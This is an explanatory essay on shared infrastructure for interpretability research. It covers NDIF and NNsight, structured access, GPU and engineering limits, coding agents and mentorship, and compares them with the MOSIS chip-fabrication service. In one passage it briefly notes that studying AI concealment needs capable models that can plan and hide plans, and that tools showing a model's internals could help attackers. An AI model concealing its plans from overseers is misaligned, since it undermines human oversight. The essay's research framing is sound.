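# Shared infrastructure and common formats for interpretability and AI safety research

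## What would shared infrastructure for AI safety research be?

Shared infrastructure for AI safety research is equipment, software and agreed conventions that many research groups use to study AI models, so that each group need not build its own. AI safety research aims to find out how AI systems can cause harm and to prevent it. One branch, interpretability, explains a model's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. This is hard outside the companies that build the largest models, because the machines cost more than most university departments can spend and developers often refuse permission to examine their models' internals. Chip designers at universities faced a similar obstacle around 1980, and a US service called MOSIS eased it by combining many researchers' designs into one production run. Some AI researchers have begun to build similar shared infrastructure for studying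 models.

### Looking inside a model

A language model takes in text and computes a score for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. The computation is a very long series of multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. The weights are the numbers fixed by training, and they stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate values of the computation, and they change with the input. A neuron is a position in a layer that holds one activation.

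Suppose, as a toy example, that someone asks a model whether a whale is a fish. One neuron receives the values 2 and 3 from the previous layer, through weights of 1 and 2, so its activation is 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8. Multiplying this by a weight of 0.5 gives a score of 4 for "no". The score for "yes" is 3, so the model answers "no". A researcher then runs the same question again, but overwrites the neuron's 8 with a 0 before the computation continues. The score for "no" drops to 0 and the answer becomes "yes". Overwriting the value is an intervention, and it shows that the answer depended on the neuron's activation, whereas reading the activation would have shown only that the neuron was active when the model answered "no".

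*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a real experiment of this kind that takes a few lines of code. The code feeds the words "The truth is the" to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and sets three neurons in one layer to 10. The model then continues with "lie" rather than "truth". This one result is weak evidence about what the three neurons do in general. They might be inactive in most sentences, or changing them might affect many unrelated answers, and it would take many more runs to find out.

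This work requires running the model in a way that lets researchers read and change its activations. Anyone can in principle do this with an open-weight model, because anyone may download the weights. A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which NVIDIA's *Models*, a catalogue of models for use on the company's chips, lists as a downloadable model of the three-trillion-weight class. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers only a service, which usually takes in text and returns text, so only the developer's staff can examine the model's internals. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* cites this difference as an argument for open release.

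Open-weight models are fairly good stand-ins for closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts them 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed models, depending on the ability. But a finding about one model need not hold for another, and people who worry about the most capable systems would like to examine those systems directly. As GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* describes, publishing a model lets anyone misuse it, while withholding it keeps outside researchers from the understanding they need to make it safe. Structured access is an attempted compromise in which the developer, or a host the developer trusts, lets people use the model through a controlled service without handing over the weights.

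### A service, an interface and a file format

People use the word "infrastructure" for at least three different things in this area.

A shared service runs models for researchers. For example, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded US project, keeps large open-weight models loaded on its machines and runs outside researchers' experiments on them.

A common interface is one agreed way to send requests to software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an application programming interface, or API, as the rules that let one piece of software communicate with another. NNsight, the programming library that goes with NDIF, is an interface in this sense because researchers can use the same kind of command to overwrite a neuron in different models.

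An interchange format is a single agreed way to record results. Neuronpedia, a public website of interpretability results, suggests what such a format has to contain. Many of its entries come from sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One entry has labelled fields recording that the autoencoder has 24,576 features, that it reads the activations at layer 8 of the model GPT-2 Small, and that its training text came from the OpenWebText collection. If every laboratory used the same fields, one laboratory's software could load another's results without anyone guessing what the numbers meant.

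Any of these can exist without the others. NNsight works on a researcher's own computer without NDIF. Ordinary commercial services run models for millions of people but offer no way to read or change an activation. Anthropic built an internal system, Garçon, for inspecting large models remotely, but it was never open to outsiders, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that each user needed a separate loaded copy of the model. The categories do overlap a little. NNsight writes each experiment to a file before sending it, and the layout of that file is also a format, though the file holds a request rather than a finding.

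The distinction matters mostly because the three fail in different ways. A service can run out of money or develop a long queue. A format costs almost nothing to maintain, but a field may keep using it long after a better one exists.

### The argument as a chain

The case for sharing is an argument in four steps:

1. Sharing lowers the cost of an experiment.
2. Lower cost brings in more researchers, and different ones.
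3. These researchers produce more sound results.
4. Those results make AI safer.

Any one of these four claims could be false even if the other three were true. The whole chain is also less likely to hold than it seems when each step sounds plausible. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones held, should give the whole chain only about 41% (0.8⁴). Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, and the step about cost, which is the easiest to measure, is the furthest from safety. Shared infrastructure might still be worth having for other reasons, such as teaching or audits of particular models.

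### What sharing does to cost

The reason to expect a saving is simple arithmetic. Let F be the fixed cost of getting a model up and running, c the further cost of each experiment, and n the number of sharers, each of whom runs one experiment. Then

average cost = F/n + c

If F is $100,000 and c is $100, a group working alone pays 100,000/1 + 100 = $100,100. If twenty groups share F, each pays 100,000/20 + 100 = $5,100. Most of the savings come from the first groups to join. Twenty more would lower the cost per group only to $2,600, and it would stay above $100 however many joined.

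F is much larger than that for the largest models. In July 2024 David Bau, the computer scientist at Northeastern University who directs NDIF, gave a talk about Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model that Meta was about to release. Bau (2024), in *Resilience and Interpretability*, estimated that the hardware needed to run it would cost about $2 million. He stressed that the cost was the same for "some little experiments" as for a big project, and called such models "effectively closed" for that reason. Splitting this fixed cost among 200 users would bring it down to $10,000 each.

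The formula treats F as constant however many people join, which holds only until the machine is full. If twenty groups fill it and a twenty-first arrives, the service needs a second machine, and the average cost per group rises from $5,100 to about $9,620. The formula also assumes that the alternative to sharing is buying. A researcher can instead rent machines by the hour from a cloud company or apply for time at a computing centre, both of which spread the price of hardware over many customers. But these customers don't share a loaded model. Each one has to fetch the weights, spread them over the machines and get the software working, and then occupies all the machines even while thinking about what to try next. NDIF's designers aim to reduce this repeated setup and idle time through co-tenancy, in which several users run different experiments on one loaded copy.

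Whether that helps depends on the size of the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a standard intervention on a family of models with between 125 million and 66 billion weights, both on their own machine and through NDIF. On their own machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size. Through NDIF there was almost no loading time, because the model was already in place, but sending the request and fetching the answer added a roughly constant delay. NDIF was faster from about 3 billion weights upward and slower for smaller models. These figures cover time and not money, but they show that the first step of the chain can fail when the model is small.

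A common interface or format instead spreads the fixed labour of writing tools across its users. The formula works better here because a program does not run out of capacity when more people copy it.

### From cheaper experiments to safer AI

Cost probably keeps people out of the field. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run these models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. But the paper leaves open whether shared national resources will reach researchers at poorer institutions, and whether those researchers know how to use them. A free service might mostly let people who already run experiments run more of them.

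Cost may also not determine which models people study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those written since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although far better open-weight models existed by then. They suspect that engineering barriers are part of the reason, which seems plausible. But many researchers may also choose small models because they are easier to analyze, in which case cheap access to large ones would change less than its supporters hope.

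Having more researchers does not necessarily produce more sound results. Suppose twenty groups each test the same false idea with a method that wrongly reports success one time in twenty. The chance that at least one group gets a positive result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and that group is the most likely to publish. But a shared service also makes it easier for a sceptic to repeat the experiment. Which effect is larger depends on whether anyone has a reason to repeat it.

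A sound research result improves safety only if somebody acts on it. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough while developers lack incentives to adopt them. If that is right, part of the problem is developers' unwillingness to use safety methods, which easier experiments won't fix. Knowledge of a model's internals can also help attackers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that people could use the transparency their tools provide to exploit a model's vulnerabilities.

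### Bau's memo of July 2024

*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024), a three-page memo dated 4 July 2024, is an early statement of the whole case for shared infrastructure. It starts with the problems in the two usual ways of offering a model. Closed services keep independent scientists from studying the internals, so few people outside a handful of companies learn how the largest systems work, and society is poorly prepared for new kinds of problems. Openly released models, on the other hand, cannot be recalled. Bau's example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI published. People used it to make sexual abuse images of children, and the company had no practical way to stop them because so many copies already existed.

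Bau's proposal is a middle way in which a host keeps the model's weights and runs researchers' code next to the model on its own machines. The code can read and overwrite activations, and can adapt the model to a new purpose. Bau took the idea of a structured-access API from a 2023 analysis by Bucknall and Trager and added a standard set of commands. If many hosts accept the same commands, tools written for one model will work on others, and outside audits can continue after release instead of being a single check before it. Bau wanted some of the hosts to be neutral parties, because a firm that builds on a model is reluctant to show its data to a developer who may be a competitor. These hosts would also limit downloads to make theft of weights easier to detect.

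This rests on an idea of safety as resilience, by which Bau means the capacity to keep adapting when something unforeseen happens, as distinct from doing well on the tests one thought of. In the July talk, Bau gave the example of a Zurich hotel whose computers had failed that week in a worldwide software outage. The staff got guests into their rooms with master keys and a paper list, but they couldn't stop the lights and heating from switching on and off through the night, because nobody there understood that part of the system or had permission to override it. Bau thinks most people who depend on AI likewise neither understand it nor have permission to override it.

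The memo is advocacy by the director of the service it discusses, and it contains no measurements. Its argument about closed models is still strong, but its argument about open ones is weaker. NDIF's first task under its National Science Foundation grant was to serve large open-weight models, especially those with more than about 100 billion weights, which most academics could download but not run. This addresses the problem of cost but not that of irrevocable release, since the weights are already public. The middle way prevents uncontrolled copies only where a developer chooses it instead of publishing the weights. Because open-weight models are less than a year or so behind closed ones, one developer's restraint may not gain much time.

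Bau counts it as an advantage of the proposal that a host could update a model automatically when someone discovers a new risk. But these updates could also keep scientists from repeating earlier experiments, because they would need the old version of the model and would not have their own copy. A host could keep old versions for research, but it would then have to decide who may still use a model that it has withdrawn as unsafe.

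*AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), a submission to the US government, later named this idea "open-inference" AI. The weights stay private, but outsiders can inspect the computation inside the host's system. The submission compares this to the web, where a site's own programs remain secret but anyone can read the code it sends to the browser. It also points to a drawback of keeping models closed. Research on the internals of reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long written monologue before answering, had centered on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave outsiders no way to look inside its own.

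## What limits interpretability and safety research today?

Shared infrastructure can enlarge the field only if lack of access is keeping it small. The main possible limits are hardware, engineering, permission to examine closed models, and people (mentors, jobs and good research ideas). Easing one of these doesn't help a group held back by another. For example, a university group with enough hardware for ten projects but only one professor, who has time to supervise three, will finish about three even if its hardware doubles. The benefit of shared infrastructure therefore depends on which limit is tightest for each group.

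### Hardware

A model runs at a practical speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the GPUs that do the arithmetic. Developers commonly store each weight in 2 bytes, so Llama 3.1 405B needs

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB

The GPUs in many research clusters have 80 GB of memory each, so 810 GB of weights alone need eleven of them. These GPUs usually come in machines of eight, so in practice a laboratory needs two machines. A model with 70 billion weights needs only 140 GB, or two GPUs, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues treat roughly that size as the most that a well-equipped laboratory can study without a large jump in difficulty.

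The best open-weight models have since grown. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the size only as "3T-class". Three trillion weights would take up 6,000 GB at 2 bytes each.

| Model size | Bytes per weight | Memory for weights | GPUs of 80 GB | GPUs of 192 GB |
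|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2 | 140 GB | 2 | 1 |
| 405 billion | 2 | 810 GB | 11 | 5 |
| 3 trillion | 2 | 6,000 GB | 75 | 32 |
| 3 trillion | 0.5 | 1,500 GB | 19 | 8 |

The last row and the last column show two ways to reduce the burden. One is to round the weights so that each takes up less memory. Rounding changes the model slightly, which matters little for many experiments but could matter for one that depends on small differences between activations. The other is to buy newer GPUs with more memory. With both methods, a 3-trillion-weight model would barely fit on one machine with eight 192 GB GPUs, leaving 36 GB for everything else.

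Real services need more GPUs than this arithmetic suggests. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week pilot of a European service modelled on NDIF, run at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. The pilot had eight 48 GB GPUs. By the same calculation, a model with 70.6 billion weights should have fitted on three of them, but it took five. GPT-2 Small, whose weights need about a quarter of a gigabyte, occupied a whole GPU because two models could not share one. The team found that GPU capacity was the main constraint on the service, while CPUs and system memory hardly mattered.

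Some methods also have to handle large amounts of activation data once the model is loaded. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each outputs 16,384 values for every token. Saving all of these at 2 bytes each takes about 4 MB per token, or 4 GB for a text of a thousand tokens. Training a sparse autoencoder on a single layer with a billion tokens requires processing about 33 TB of activations. On a smaller scale, participants in the Ansbach pilot had to wait a long time to download activation data.

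Most universities lack the hardware to work with the largest open-weight models. Hardware hardly restricts work on models with a few billion parameters, which fit on one GPU.

### Which models researchers study

If hardware were the main limit, researchers would presumably study the largest models their hardware could run. A count of 184 papers, made by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, gives some evidence on this, although it stops in 2024 and is now dated. They started from the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research and removed surveys, tutorials, papers without experiments and anything older than 2019. They also removed papers that used only closed models, models the researchers had built themselves, or models outside the transformer family, which includes nearly all current language models. For each remaining paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score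 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. If a model had no published score, they estimated one from models of similar size.

MMLU offers four answers to each question, so guessing earns about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40%, which is not far above chance. The gap in size was also widening. The median open-weight model released in 2019 and 2020 was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

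Recording only the largest model in each paper and leaving out the tiny models that researchers train for themselves both make the field look more ambitious than it was. Using a review's reference list has the opposite effect, because such lists favour older, established work, and a paper published in spring 2023 would have reported experiments from 2022, before most of the better open-weight models existed.

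The 60.6% is weak evidence that hardware was scarce. Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from September 2023, scores about 60% on MMLU, and its weights need about 14 GB, so anyone with one good GPU could have studied it. Since its release, at least, hardware can't explain why a group kept to models scoring below 40%. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect engineering, but that doesn't explain it very well either, because a model of that size doesn't have to be split across machines. I put more weight on habit and deliberate choice, since researchers had good reasons to prefer small models.

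Small models take little enough compute to run that researchers can do proper controls. In the experiment where changing three neurons turned "truth" into "lie", a careful researcher would want to repeat the run with several hundred random sets of three neurons to see how often an arbitrary change has the same effect. Small models also make it easier to test a new method. Many teams have already studied GPT-2 Small, so researchers can check the method's results against earlier findings.

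The choice is worse for some safety questions. For example, researchers won't learn much about concealment from GPT-2 Small, because a model has to be able to plan before it can hide a plan. Cheap access to large models would matter most for research on behaviour that only capable models show, and much less for research on methods.

### Engineering

The code for an intervention on a small model is short. In the three-neuron experiment from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the intervention takes six lines with standard tools and three with NNsight, so NNsight saves only three lines.

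When a model is too large for one GPU, the software has to split the weights across several. It often splits individual layers too, so the values a researcher wants to overwrite may sit on more than one GPU. Code written for a small model may crash or change only some of those values. The researcher has to learn how the serving software divides the work, collect the pieces, make the change and distribute the result again. Another group repeating the experiment has to rebuild much of this setup.

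The Ansbach pilot is an unusually clear example of a project limited by engineering rather than hardware. A partner university in Erlangen lent the team a machine with eight 192 GB GPUs, whose combined 1,536 GB is nearly twice the memory needed for the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. But the NDIF software required administrator rights that the computing centre did not give its users. It was also designed to run permanently, while the centre allotted time in fixed sessions, and it was written for NVIDIA GPUs, while the machine's were from AMD. Heithoff and colleagues found that supporting the AMD GPUs needed only minor changes, but the lack of administrator rights required extensive reconfiguration. They ran out of time before they could deploy the full service there.

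### What coding agents change

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. They have made part of this work much cheaper. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

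| Task | Period | Finished without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October 2026 | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August–October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August–October 2026 | 25% |

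OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise since March does not measure ability alone.

Agents finished only a quarter of the tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models, the kind of work that makes large models hard to study. This favours shared services, whose staff do the work once for everybody. But 25% probably understates what agents can do for a university, because OpenAI's engineers serve new models to a huge number of users, while an academic group mostly has to adapt existing open-source software for a few people. The figure also counts only tasks that agents finished alone, and an agent that needs one correction can still save days.

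AI agents weaken the case for common interfaces and file formats more than the case for shared services. One reason to agree on an interface is to avoid the tedium of rewriting an experiment for each new model, but agents can now do much of that rewriting. They can also write much of the code for converting one laboratory's files into another's format, provided that the files record what their numbers mean, since otherwise an agent has to guess, as a person would.

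Agents can't add GPU memory, and they may well make hardware scarcer. Suppose a project takes 10 weeks of programming and 10 weeks of running experiments and thinking about them. Agents that program five times as fast would cut the total from 20 weeks to 12, and even infinitely fast programming would leave 10. Researchers would then start the next project sooner and need the GPUs again. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026 as the use of agents spread. OpenAI's computing power also grew substantially, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents. A university that gets the agents without the extra computing power should expect a smaller gain.

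Agents also cost money. According to figures in EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 worth a day. Outsiders can manage with much less, and OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced ChatGPT models. Still, a group that could never afford an engineer may not be able to afford heavy agent use either.

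### Permission

Outsiders can examine a closed model's activations only if its developer lets them, however much money or engineering they have. How much this limits research depends on the question. Researchers need access to a particular closed model to find out why it misbehaved, but they can study how highly capable models represent a lie by using an open-weight model, if it is capable enough.

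By that standard, the limit has loosened. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI reports a score of 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot chose which comparisons to publish, and one benchmark doesn't show that the models are equal. But researchers can now download a model in the same range as the leading closed models. They no longer need a developer's permission to study a model that capable, but they do need 75 GPUs, which a shared service can provide.

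Working for a developer is still the most reliable way to get permission, so who gets it depends partly on who is hired and trained.

### Mentors, jobs and ideas

Newcomers to research usually need someone experienced to tell them which problems are worth attempting and when a result is too good to be true. The admissions figures in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* give some idea of how scarce such people are. MATS, an AI safety fellowship, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. For summer 2026, it made offers to 126 of its 2,203 applicants (5.7%).

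A low acceptance rate doesn't prove a shortage of mentors, since a paid fellowship attracts many people who aren't ready for it. Two other numbers are more telling. After a first screening, a score based on a language model's grading removed 1,187 applicants, about 60% of those remaining. MATS did this deliberately, to get the pool down to a size that mentors could review, so their time helped to set the cut-off. The mentors then ranked 189 people, of whom 63 went onto a waiting list. Not every ranked applicant was necessarily good enough, but it looks as though places ran out before suitable candidates did. (The middle of the process is a little uncertain: MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* counts 1,059 people at the stage where they applied to individual mentors, and the other analysis counts 804.)

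Money, rather than mentors' time, may have limited the number of fellows in that round. According to its call for applications, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing and office space. The programme seems to have had more mentors than its fellows' places required, so some mentors might have taken a second or third fellow if MATS could have paid for them. MATS describes AI safety as short of talent, though as an organization that trains people, it has an interest in saying so.

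At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU per hour, the $12,000 computing allowance pays for one GPU for more than five months, eleven for about 15 days, or 75 for little more than two days. Without a shared service, that is enough for a fellow to do serious work on small and medium-sized models, but not on Kimi K3.1 Pro at 2 bytes per weight. A fellow who used agents as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher would spend the whole allowance in five days.

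Jobs seem less scarce for people who get through this kind of training. MATS reports that 80% of its fellows who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and it accepts roughly 80% of the fellows who apply to stay for a further 6 to 12 months. Mentors had already picked these people from a large pool, so their success is weak evidence about the prospects of other applicants. Demand inside the companies is also rising. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's tally of work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, which the company linked to new hires, transfers of existing staff and the aftermath of a security incident in July. Some of this hiring probably draws experienced people away from universities, where they would have trained others.

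A shortage of ideas is harder to measure than a shortage of places. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) advertised a residency for professors, founders and senior engineers from other fields, paid at a rate equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. It did not require a background in machine learning. Anthropic's reason was that, as models become more capable, success in AI research increasingly depends on choosing worthwhile questions and planning how to pursue them. Although this is a recruitment notice, the salary is some evidence that Anthropic, which already has plenty of GPUs and agents, places a high value on that judgement.

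Access still matters for everyone else. Besides a salary, Anthropic's residents get a mentor, a computing budget and frontier models, whereas a physics professor who stays at a university may have the judgement but none of this support. People also acquire judgement partly by running experiments and seeing them fail, so cheaper experiments now could produce more mentors in a few years. The Ansbach pilot suggests that immediate demand is modest, at least among specialists. The team offered free GPUs by e-mail and on Discord to people already working on interpretability. They received 29 applications from across Europe, and Heithoff and colleagues accepted 16.

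A fellowship could test whether access to models or mentorship helps researchers more by randomly giving half the people on its waiting list free use of large models and the other half an hour a week with a mentor. A year later, reviewers who don't know which group each person was in could judge the work.

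## How did shared fabrication change chip design?

University researchers who wanted to design chips in the 1970s lacked much the same things that outside AI researchers lack today. A factory cost far more than they could spend, and the few companies with the know-how rarely let outsiders in. By about 1982, 120 universities were teaching chip design, and students could send a design over a computer network and receive chips a couple of months later. MOSIS, the shared service that got the chips made, was the last of several changes that made this possible. It usually gets much of the credit, but the earlier changes also contributed a good deal.

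### Chips before 1979

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a piece of silicon. A designer draws the pattern for each layer. A mask maker turns each drawing into a mask, which works like a stencil, and a factory uses the masks one after another to print the layers onto a round silicon wafer. Workers then cut the wafer into small rectangles, called dies, and seal each die in a package with metal pins.

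In the 1970s, the same company usually designed and manufactured a chip. Its designers followed the factory's design rules, which set the narrowest lines and gaps that the factory could print reliably. Lynn Conway, who was a computer designer at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), describes rule books of 40 pages or more, with a different book for each process, in *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* (2012). Her main collaborator, Carver Mead, a Caltech physicist who consulted for Intel, noted in *VLSI and Technological Innovation* (1979) that many companies' rules were very similar, yet each company kept its own secret. File formats were secret too. Kuan and West report in *Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence* (2020) that Calma, which owned the leading format for chip drawings, refused to share it with Caltech.

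Before shared fabrication, an engineer inside a chip company could slip an experimental design into a regular production run, but an outsider needed a friend at the factory. The outsider then had to learn that factory's rules, alignment marks and paperwork, and wait many months for the chips. Conway (1981) wrote in *The MPC Adventures* that masks and wafers for one prototype cost $15,000 to $20,000 and took three or four months if all went well. Hon (1979) observed in *Implementing VLSI Systems in a Research Environment* that people had traditionally designed chips only for uses likely to need large numbers of them.

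The companies also faced a problem, because chips would soon be too complex for the old ways of designing them. Mead compared a chip of the mid-1960s to the street map of a small town, and a 1979 microprocessor to that of the whole Los Angeles basin. The price of a new factory was rising beyond what a start-up could raise, from one or two million dollars to tens of millions. Mead thought that new design methods would come from many small groups working independently, and that such groups could exist only if a few rich companies sold fabrication as a service.

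### Design rules that scale

Conway's way around the rule books, which she worked out in early 1977, was to stop stating lengths in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Her rules state every length as a multiple of one unit, λ (lambda), which depends on the factory:

λ = ½ × the largest of the factory's minimum widths, gaps, extensions and overlaps

Suppose a factory can print lines 4 microns wide on one layer but needs 6 microns on another. If a rule sets all lines at 2λ, then λ must be 3 microns, and lines on the first layer are 6 microns wide, 50% wider than necessary. Mead and Conway recovered some of this space by tuning the rules, for example by setting metal lines at 3λ and lines on the other two wiring layers at 2λ. The finished set of rules took up two pages.

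Because the rules are ratios, a drawing can be reused when the factory process changes. Conway's students in 1978 used a process with a λ of 3 microns, and the next year's students used one with a λ of 2.5 microns. A metal line 3λ wide would have come out 9 microns wide in the first process and 7.5 microns wide in the second, from the same drawing.

Mead admitted that the common rules at first made chips larger and slower than rules tuned to one factory did. He estimated that tuning gained perhaps a factor of two, while better design of the whole system, with many parts working at once, could gain a factor of a thousand or more. The second number was a forecast, but the reasoning suited researchers because they wanted to find out whether an idea worked, and they could do that with a chip that was somewhat too big.

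Mead proposed to separate designers from factories completely, using the design rules, a standard file format and a standard test chip. The factory would print the test chip at several places on every wafer, and its contract would require only that these test chips work. If they did, the designer would be responsible for any circuit that failed.

### An open file format

Each design program produced its own kind of file, and each mask maker needed files in its own format. Connecting ten programs to ten mask formats would take 100 converters, one for each pair. With a shared intermediate format, it would take only 20, one for each program and one for each mask format. Ron Ayres and Ivan Sutherland at Caltech created such a format, the Caltech Intermediate Form (CIF), and in the winter of 1977–78 a group that included Robert Sproull and Dick Lyon wrote a formal definition of it.

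A CIF file is a list of shapes. A typical fragment picks a layer, draws a wire between two points and places a rectangle with a given length, width and centre. The file contains nothing about any particular mask-making machine. Kuan and West measured the format's definition at less than a third the length of the one for Rich Text Format, a simple word-processing format of the 1980s.

CIF spread mainly because a service people wanted to use required it, though being simple and open probably helped. Conway recalled that her group told the universities, "if you send a CIF file to us we will implement your project", and that they all switched. By 1988 MOSIS also accepted Calma's format.

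### The course and the textbook

Mead and Conway began writing a textbook in 1977 and tried out draft chapters in courses at four universities. The first full test was a course Conway taught at MIT in autumn 1978, with 32 students and 9 auditors. She lectured for seven weeks, and the students then had seven weeks to design a chip. On 6 December she sent 19 designs to PARC over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Her colleagues there combined them into one layout, a company called Micro Mask made the masks, and a Hewlett-Packard laboratory printed the wafers. The chips reached MIT 43 days later.

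Some of the designs worked. One student, Guy Steele, attempted an entire processor for the programming language LISP, but it failed because of three wiring errors. The failures showed Conway constraints that the design method had left out and topics missing from the textbook. She turned her lecture notes into a guide for instructors, and in the summer of 1979 PARC used videotapes of the course to train lecturers from other universities. Conway thinks these notes, rather than the textbook alone, were the first full account of the method.

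### Many designs on one wafer

Other universities could now teach the course, but they had no practical way to get their students' chips made. Mead wanted each of them to deal directly with mask makers and factories, as he did at Caltech. Conway thought this depended too much on personal contacts and unwritten expertise. In 1979 her group announced MPC79, a project to make chips for every class that met a common deadline. A senior academic asked PARC's director to cancel it, calling Conway "crazy", but the director let it go ahead.

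The price was low because many designs shared each multi-project wafer. A set of masks costs about the same whether it carries one design or forty, and most student designs are small. According to the Good Science Project, the average research chip took up about a twentieth of a wafer. MPC79 put 82 designs on two sets of masks. If each set and its wafers cost the usual $15,000 to $20,000, the total was $30,000 to $40,000, or about $370 to $490 per design. This estimate agrees with Conway's figure of a few hundred dollars, although it leaves out packaging and her team's work.

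| Run | Designs | Who sent them | From deadline to finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT course, 1978 | 19 | one university | 43 days |
| MPC79, 1979 | 82 | 124 designers at 12 universities | 29 days |
| MPC580, 1980 | 171 | over 250 designers at 15 universities and research organizations | about 6 weeks |

Software automated much of MPC79, but Alan Bell of PARC still read every message from the designers, which he could not keep doing if the number of messages kept growing. In 1980 Xerox handed its methods over to the Information Sciences Institute (ISI), a University of Southern California institute that did a lot of research for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. ISI automated the message handling and opened MOSIS in January 1981 with DARPA funding.

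### One design's trip through MOSIS

USC Information Sciences Institute's *The MOSIS System (what it is and how to use it)* (1984) follows an imaginary customer named Olive, who works for the Navy and has designed a chip to analyse sonar signals. Olive first needs approval from DARPA or the National Science Foundation, because MOSIS serves only people with government sponsors.

Olive then e-mails MOSIS to announce a new project. The message gives her account and password, the type of process she wants, the values of λ she can accept (1.5 to 2.5 microns) and the number of pads, which are the metal contacts that connect a chip to the outside world. A program replies with a project number. Next she sends the CIF file. The program checks that the file arrived intact and follows the format's grammar. It also measures the drawing and counts the pads. If it finds only 23 of the 24 pads she declared,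 it rejects the file and she must send a corrected one.

The program does not check whether the drawing obeys the design rules or whether the circuit would work. ISI compared itself to a publisher who prints conference papers exactly as submitted, spelling mistakes included. Skipping these checks kept the service cheap and let designers use any method they liked, but they had to find their own mistakes.

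Once the file passes, Olive asks for fabrication and her design joins a queue. When the run closes, the staff pack small designs together onto dies, and many kinds of die onto a wafer, which often carries more than 100 designs. They convert the layout into the mask maker's format and send it on magnetic tape. Cohen and Lewicki (1981), who ran the service, said in *MOSIS* that they then drove the finished masks a few miles across Silicon Valley to a factory, slowly, so as not to break them.

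MOSIS owned no factory and bought each run from an outside company. Cohen and Lewicki gave factories their own design rules instead of asking for theirs, and turned away any factory that would follow the rules only with exceptions. When the wafers came back, the staff tested small standard circuits on every die to tell a factory's faults from a designer's.

They also ordered spares. Their aim was a better than 90% chance that each designer would get at least two dies free of manufacturing defects. Suppose that half the dies for a design are good. With six copies, the chance of at least two good ones is

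1 − (0.5⁶ + 6 × 0.5⁶) = 89%

which just misses the target. A seventh copy raises it to 94%.

The tests could still miss a fault nobody had thought of. In one early run, an employee at the mask shop retyped a file by hand and swapped one layer between two dies. Both dies carried identical test circuits, so every test passed even though the chips did not work. Cohen and Lewicki realized afterwards that a label on every layer would have revealed the swap.

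Olive receives her packaged chips by post, with the test measurements and a diagram of the connections. In the manual's example, she reports that 23 of 25 chips run at full speed. The two bad ones came from the same position on two different wafers, so she suspects a flaw in the mask. MOSIS used such reports to decide which companies to keep working with.

### What MOSIS achieved in the 1980s

Use of shared fabrication grew about sevenfold, from 258 wafers in 1981 to 1,790 in 1985, according to the Good Science Project. A researcher typically paid 5 to 10% of the price of a whole wafer, and in 1988 the cheapest chips cost $258. ISI claimed savings of "one to two orders of magnitude", or a factor of 10 to 100. Paying 5 to 10% cuts the price by a factor of 10 to 20, so the lower end of ISI's range is safer to quote for an ordinary project.

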